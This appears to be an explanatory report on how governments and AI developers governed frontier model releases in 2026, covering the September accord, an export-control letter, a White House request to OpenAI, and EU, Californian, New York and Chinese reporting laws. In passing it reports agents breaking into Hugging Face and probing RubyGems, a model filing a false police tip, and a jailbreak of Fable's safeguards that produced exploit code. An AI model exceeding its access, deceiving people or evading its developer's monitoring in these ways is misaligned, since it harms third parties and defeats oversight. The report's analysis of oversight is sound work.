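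The proposal has the same weakness as the Deployment Safety Board, because it also depends on people bringing their models to the board. Technical monitoring would help, because the team could notice a model running without permission. Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the companies, which could set up the two bodies but give them little power. They suggest that governments could offer companies energy or better security in exchange for openness. This might persuade a company to inform the government, but it wouldn't protect a board member who angers the chief executive.

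### The White House accord of September 2026

On the day of the Times report, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman, one of the two executives who reportedly made OpenAI's daily security decisions, signed for OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign.

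webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full the four layers of "controls and audits" that the accord requires. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether the models hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must make sure the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator must also assess whether it does. An independent committee of the board must receive reports from all of these people and ensure the company fixes any problems.

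This resembles Schuett's three lines of defense with an outside auditor added. It covers training as well as deployment, so it should apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open the possibility that some of these steps will later become law.

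The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, and agreed on several dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By then SpaceX represented xAI.

| What each company will do | Deadline | Stated power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | None; it checks the controls and has problems fixed |
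| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | None; it assesses the controls |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | None |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | None, unless a company writes one into its standards |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | None; it receives reports and ensures that problems are fixed |

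None of these bodies has the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must "ensure" that the company fixes problems, and a determined committee could argue that this requires delaying a launch. But the company could also read the requirement as allowing it to launch first and fix the problem later. The accord doesn't settle which reading is right, and if the company released open weights, it couldn't recall them to fix a problem.

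The accord does best on access to the evidence, since the committee hears from the internal team and the auditor as well as from management. It is much weaker on timing. Its deadlines apply to creating the bodies, not to individual launches, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the audit in the summer without breaking its promise.

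Protection from dismissal depends on each company's structure. The accord calls for an independent committee, but at Meta the directors on it would owe their seats to Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. OpenAI is in a better position, because its Safety and Security Committee already has a veto. But that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. If the company satisfied the accord with a different committee of its own board, the committee that receives the auditors' reports might not be the one that can halt a release.

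The accord also keeps the existing default, so a company can release a model even if the committee has not met. It doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside if executives overrule the internal team or dismiss an auditor. The task force may partly fill this gap. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But an override that hasn't yet harmed anyone may not count as an incident.

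The companies could close most of these gaps themselves in the minimum standards due on 31 January. They could do much of this with one sentence barring any new frontier model from entering internal use or leaving the company until the board committee has seen the auditor's findings and approved. So far, the companies have agreed that they "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House description quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

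## How did the US government gain a say over releases in 2026?

The September accord left every launch decision with the companies. But the US government had already intervened in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. Congress had passed no law giving officials power over AI releases, so they relied on a 2018 export-control statute and on a request that OpenAI would have found risky to refuse.

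### An executive order that disclaims any licence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and shared it only with selected organisations. The company made this decision itself because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

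Mythos also worried the White House, which drafted an order on testing such models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that President Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day review because he feared it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as his AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified threshold based on a model's hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it before release,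 and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

Under one clause of the order, the section on frontier models can't be read as authority for a compulsory licence. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section, another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and developers can't sue to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers ten days later without breaching the order.

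### What the 30 days run to

The order offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order the same way. Many other accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

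Suppose Northmoor planned to give twenty hospitals and security firms a preview of Tarn on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 2 March, 30 days earlier. The order doesn't limit how long the preview may last, so if officials wanted a longer one, the public could wait much more than 30 days without anyone exceeding the order's limit.

The 30-day period also limits the government's access without requiring a decision at the end. The Brennan Center points out that the order has no provision for what happens if the testers haven't finished, or if they and the developer disagree about how to fix a problem. On paper, Northmoor could release the model anyway. That makes the order weaker than notice with a waiting period, under which the reviewer can at least object.

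### How an export-control letter took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of defenders. Government testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the release. At 5:21pm on 12 June, the company received a government order covering both versions, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

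The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes it. Lutnick required Anthropic, without explaining why, to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs, as Lawfare explains. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July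 that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve the letters, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The government cannot use an export-control letter to order a company to stop serving Americans. But US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreigners in the United States, such as an Indian engineer in Texas, and even Anthropic's own foreign staff.

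Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Checking people as they logged in wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests reach a model through other companies' software and automated agents, and any of those requests may come from a foreign employee. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

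The letter is therefore most powerful against general access. If Northmoor were only previewing Tarn with twenty hospitals that knew their staff's nationalities, it could cut off the foreign users and keep serving the rest.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block everyone and knew the letter would do so. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. That supports this reading, because a pause would have affected Americans too.

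### The evidence and the law behind the letter

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

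Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said that Commerce's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, although they may have formed this view only after the letter.

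The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. A statute allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending it to all foreigners.

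More fundamentally, using a model remotely may not count as an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the bureau concluded that remote access to cloud software did not. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks this power now. The best argument for treating remote access as an export is that a foreign rival could copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The rules on foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare's analysis was more favorable to Commerce and found the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

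Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to stop. Such controls are hard to challenge in court anyway, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

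### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's users regained access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so a dispute about two models changed how Anthropic will launch later ones.

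Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter gave no criteria for doing so and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. In public he said the department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports, but another developer could not test its own model against that standard.

### Why OpenAI agreed to a request

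In late June OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the one run by the National Cyber Director. They wanted it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. OpenAI never received an export-control letter. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the government had asked a US developer to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

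OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but instead began a preview that day with about 20 companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, so the government's request delayed the launch by 13 days.

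A request like this works if the developer expects refusing to cost more than waiting. Suppose a two-week wait would cost Northmoor $50 million, while a shutdown after launch would cost it $400 million. If Northmoor thinks refusing carries a 30% chance of a shutdown, the expected cost of refusing is $120 million, so it waits. It would make the same choice even if it were confident of winning in court a year later. In July Kessler made the threat fairly explicit. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

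The threat may not be the only reason OpenAI worked with officials on the release. Axios's source said that work began before Anthropic's models went offline. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the preview the best path to a broad launch within weeks, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

### Who chose the customers

Accounts differ on how much say officials had over which 20 companies took part. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about their participation, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

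By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where officials and companies share information about software flaws and fix them. One source said it would also give the White House control over who gets early access to models.

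A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial is consistent with the wording of the executive order, but not with the case of Mythos 5 in late June, when Anthropic restored access only for what it called "the approved set of providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). For GPT-5.6, the denial is legally accurate, since OpenAI needed no licence, but it leaves out why OpenAI waited.

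The choice of partners matters even if the wait is short, because it determines which defenders get a head start. A small hospital that is left off the list has no one it can ask for the reason.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others at the White House to go through the finished or nearly finished framework. The administration said it would not publish the framework, which was still secret in mid-October when Conner (2026) examined the system in *The Many Open Questions*.

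Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, pieces together what it reportedly contains:

- It covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither term had a clear definition.
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, not a single agency.
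- The model stays in a high-security environment, and employees have limited access to it.

Nolan takes the last point to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use a model under review. That would be an unusual limit on internal deployment, but the reported wording is too short to confirm this reading.

The framework appears to leave out open weights, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. If Northmoor submitted Tarn for review in March and published its weights in December, the framework would cover the first launch, which officials could still reverse, but not the irreversible release of the weights. Some open-weight developers also dislike the exemption because they fear customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

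### The testers and the White House

CAISSI is small for the work it has. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and members of Congress asked why in August.

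Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. According to an earlier story, summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), three senior CAISSI officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce.

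The change could help CAISSI, since testers close to the White House may get more money and attention. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so the people measuring the danger would answer to those who decide what to do about it. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it did. The FDA must publish its internal disputes about newly approved drugs, while CAISSI currently publishes nothing that would show a finding had been overridden.

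### Judged as a launch rule

| | Executive Order 14409 | Export-control letter | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer; the NSA's director decides only which models are covered | The Commerce Department | The developer in law; officials from several offices in practice |
| On what grounds? | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Risk of foreign military use; Commerce has not published its evidence | Capability similar to Mythos; no published standard |
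| By when? | Access ends after 30 days at most, but no decision is due | No deadline; the controls last until Commerce lifts them | No deadline; it took 13 days |
| With what appeal? | None | None in the letter; a lawsuit on narrow grounds | None, because there is no formal decision to challenge |

The order gave Commerce only a consulting role in designing the review, but it was Commerce that took a model off the market. In a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick who in the administration decides whether access to the model can be restored, and by what criteria. A developer planning a launch would also need to know who decides and by what criteria.

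The administration defends its approach mostly by pointing to speed and flexibility. Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and writing a regulation takes months. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, said that in two weeks the department had protected security while keeping the country ahead in AI. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but doubts that more regulation "equates to more national security". Both interventions ended within three weeks, far less time than an FDA review takes. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly opposes the current system, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

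This is a fair defence of having an emergency power but a weaker defence of the letter, because the government had tested Fable before launch and could have raised its objections then. Withdrawing the model after launch also disrupted customers who had built products on it. The benefit is uncertain too, because on 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable's overall performance, according to CNBC, though that doesn't show it was equally good at hacking. Sacks responded that the United States would lose the AI race if it burdened itself with rules that other countries would ignore.

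Critics on the left and right call the result a licensing system without rules. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained to Fortune that the informal regime has "no consistent rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. The secrecy also makes the government's motives hard to judge. The Defense Department had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of Claude. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the export controls, but outsiders can't verify that without the technical evidence.

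Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking threshold could show developers how to stay just below it. In a September letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework. The coalition asked it to publish the standards, structure and procedures. Disclosing which official decides, the deadline and how to appeal would not help an attacker.

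## What must developers tell governments before and after a release?

US officials improvised their interventions in the summer of 2026, but several governments have standing laws on what developers must report. Laws in the European Union, California and China are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these laws require developers to notify the government but leave the launch decision to the developer. China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release.

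| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the recipient may do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | A model's training passes, or will pass, a computing threshold | European Commission | Two weeks | Put the model under the strictest duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Model Report | The model goes on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | By launch, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Test the model; request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The same, if the developer has broken the law behind the report |
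| EU incident report | A serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of it | The same | The same |
| California transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public | At or before deployment | The attorney general can sue if the report is missing or false | $1 million per violation |
| California internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Share it with other officials | The same |
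| California incident report | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Share it with other officials | The same |
| New York incident report | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | Share it with other officials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
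| China's assessment and filing | A public service that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before launch, in practice | Test the model, demand changes or refuse the filing | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

### The European Union hears first but cannot hold a launch

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under *Article 52* of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will.

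Developers plan the computing power for a training run in advance, so the duty can arise before the model exists. None of the other laws requires notice this early. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, and it doesn't start a waiting period. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the full duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its developer didn't report it.

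The Model Report contains much more. It describes the model, its risks and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The report comes from the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Northmoor could send it to the AI Office an hour before launching Tarn and still be on time. If Northmoor acted in good faith and sent an interim report, it could finish the full one up to 15 business days later.

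The Code requires the developer to decide whether the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. This is close to self-certification, though a regulator can challenge the developer's judgement afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show another way that it complies with the Act.

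### What the Commission has done with its powers since August

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027, and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still a proposal, noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

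The strongest of these powers is in *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requesting extra safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It can request a withdrawal without meeting either condition, as long as the withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". A developer might well contest a withdrawal requested without an evaluation.

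A developer can be fined for refusing what the Act calls a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The developer gets a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If Northmoor had a turnover of $10 billion, it could be fined up to $300 million, which is all the profit it expected from the June launch in the first section's example.

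The European Commission has so far used its milder powers. It describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

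OpenAI and Anthropic have both received requests for information about how they contain and test their models. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal requests have an advantage over a purely voluntary system because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one or answering it misleadingly. How well the AI Office can use the answers depends partly on its staff. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

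### California and New York rely on publication

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties and its penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require any official to read the report, and the developer can deploy the model as soon as the report is published.

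The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

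SB 53 is unusual in explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The office can pass the summary to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it can't order the developer to stop. It keeps the summaries confidential, so outside researchers can't check them.

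Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
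- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these lets officials learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a large company. For Northmoor, it would be about 0.3% of the profit from the June launch, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

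The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended text drops this prohibition and largely copies California's law, but it keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that receives reports but can't veto a release. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying themselves and their owners.

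### China's filing works as permission for public services

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and an algorithm filing from anyone who offers the public in mainland China a generative service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. As written, this looks like a duty to notify, and the older rules on algorithms allow providers to file up to ten working days after launch.

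In practice, the company submits its model to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which tests it and passes the case to the national office. A public chatbot can't launch until the company receives a filing number, so the process works as prior approval. The administration grants approval fairly often, and had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

The tests mostly cover what the model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company samples at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination or privacy. A model as good at hacking as Tarn could pass, because the tests were not designed to measure that danger.

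The Measures apply only to developers that offer a service to the public in China, so they exclude internal use and probably the mere publication of weights. These developers must also report illegal content they find in their services. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, China and the EU. California passed its law two months later.

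### Following Tarn through the EU and California rules

Suppose Northmoor is a Californian company with the $10 billion turnover used above, has signed the EU's Code, and trained Tarn with 3 × 10^26 operations. Tarn is above both thresholds. Northmoor knew this when it planned the training run, so it had to notify the European Commission within two weeks, well before Tarn was finished in February. California required no notice of the training.

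In March Northmoor's engineers start using Tarn, which California law lets them do without telling anyone. If Northmoor sent its last quarterly summary on 1 March and assessed the risks of using Tarn internally on 2 March, the Office of Emergency Services might not hear of the assessment until 1 June. By then Tarn could have damaged Northmoor's systems or broken into someone else's.

The EU AI Act's application to internal use is disputed. The Act can treat a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Apollo Research says the Act could also apply if a developer's staff in the EU used the output of an internal system running abroad.

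However, the Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (both exclusions are reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws). The exclusions are meant to avoid undermining research and development (*Recital 25*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Some of the work Northmoor's engineers do fits them, such as testing Tarn, but some fits them badly, such as writing code for products the company already sells. If all the engineers work in California and nothing they make reaches the EU, the argument for applying the Act is weak.

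*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Even if the Commission is right, Northmoor could owe a risk assessment in March without owing a Model Report until Tarn goes on the market.

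In April, twenty hospitals and security firms get the preview of Tarn. If one of them is in Lyon, Northmoor has probably placed the model on the EU market, even if it charges nothing, and the Model Report is due. The report is not due if all twenty are American. California counts a preview as deployment unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Hospitals that use Tarn to find flaws in their own networks are customers rather than testers, so Northmoor should publish its transparency report in April. But Northmoor makes the first judgment about the preview's purpose, so it could call the preview a trial and publish nothing until June.

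If Northmoor publishes a report in April, the June launch may not require another one in California, since Tarn would no longer be new. Access to Tarn would expand from the staff of twenty organisations to anyone with an account, based on a report about the preview.

In September Northmoor releases an update that makes Tarn better at working alone for long periods. California requires a new transparency report if the update "substantially" modifies the model, but the law doesn't define that word. Under the EU Code, Northmoor must revise its Model Report before releasing a change that materially undermines its reasons for judging Tarn safe enough. In both cases Northmoor decides whether the update meets the threshold. The FDA can approve the limits of future updates to a medical device in advance, but neither law provides for a regulator to do this for models.

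The EU rules don't cover most changes that customers make to a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Tarn that would be 10^26 operations, which few customers could afford, but removing Tarn's safeguards might take a tiny fraction of that.

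The December release of Tarn's weights exposes the largest gap in California's law. Publishing weights counts as deployment, but the duty to report applies to a new or substantially modified model, and these are the same weights that Northmoor has been running since September. On a literal reading, Northmoor could release the weights, the one step it can never reverse, without publishing anything further. A court might read the law less literally, and Northmoor's own safety framework might require a new assessment, which the state could enforce.

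The EU does better here. It exempts free open-source models from some paperwork, but a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows no such exemption from the duties on systemic risk. Since users can strip the safeguards from published weights, Northmoor would almost certainly have to revise its Model Report before the release. But the AI Office would have no set period to read the revision and object before the release became irreversible.

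### Incidents that happen during tests

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Code sets fixed deadlines for this, counted from the day the developer learns its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. As with US drug reports, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

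OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the law required this report but may not require one for similar incidents in future. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model. Because GPT-5.6 was already on sale, OpenAI could hardly argue that the whole incident was research on an unreleased product. A future case involving only an unreleased model could be harder, because the developer could try to make that argument.

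OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office had received no formal report. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September and said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. Euractiv presents the missing report as one that EU rules required, but also notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The developer makes that judgement first, so the AI Office will not learn of an incident the developer considers minor unless someone else finds it.

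California's definition is even narrower. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether they did is arguable. Arnold and Llerena use the incident to argue for stronger duties to share information.

### Would the false police tip have required a report?

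In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described such cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

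Probably none of these laws required Anthropic to report the tip. It fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law, because nobody died or was injured and the model misled the police rather than its developer. It is also unclear whether that law covers Haiku 4.5, since Anthropic hasn't published how much computing power it used to train the model. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition is similar, so the tip would not have qualified under it either. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China, which this was not.

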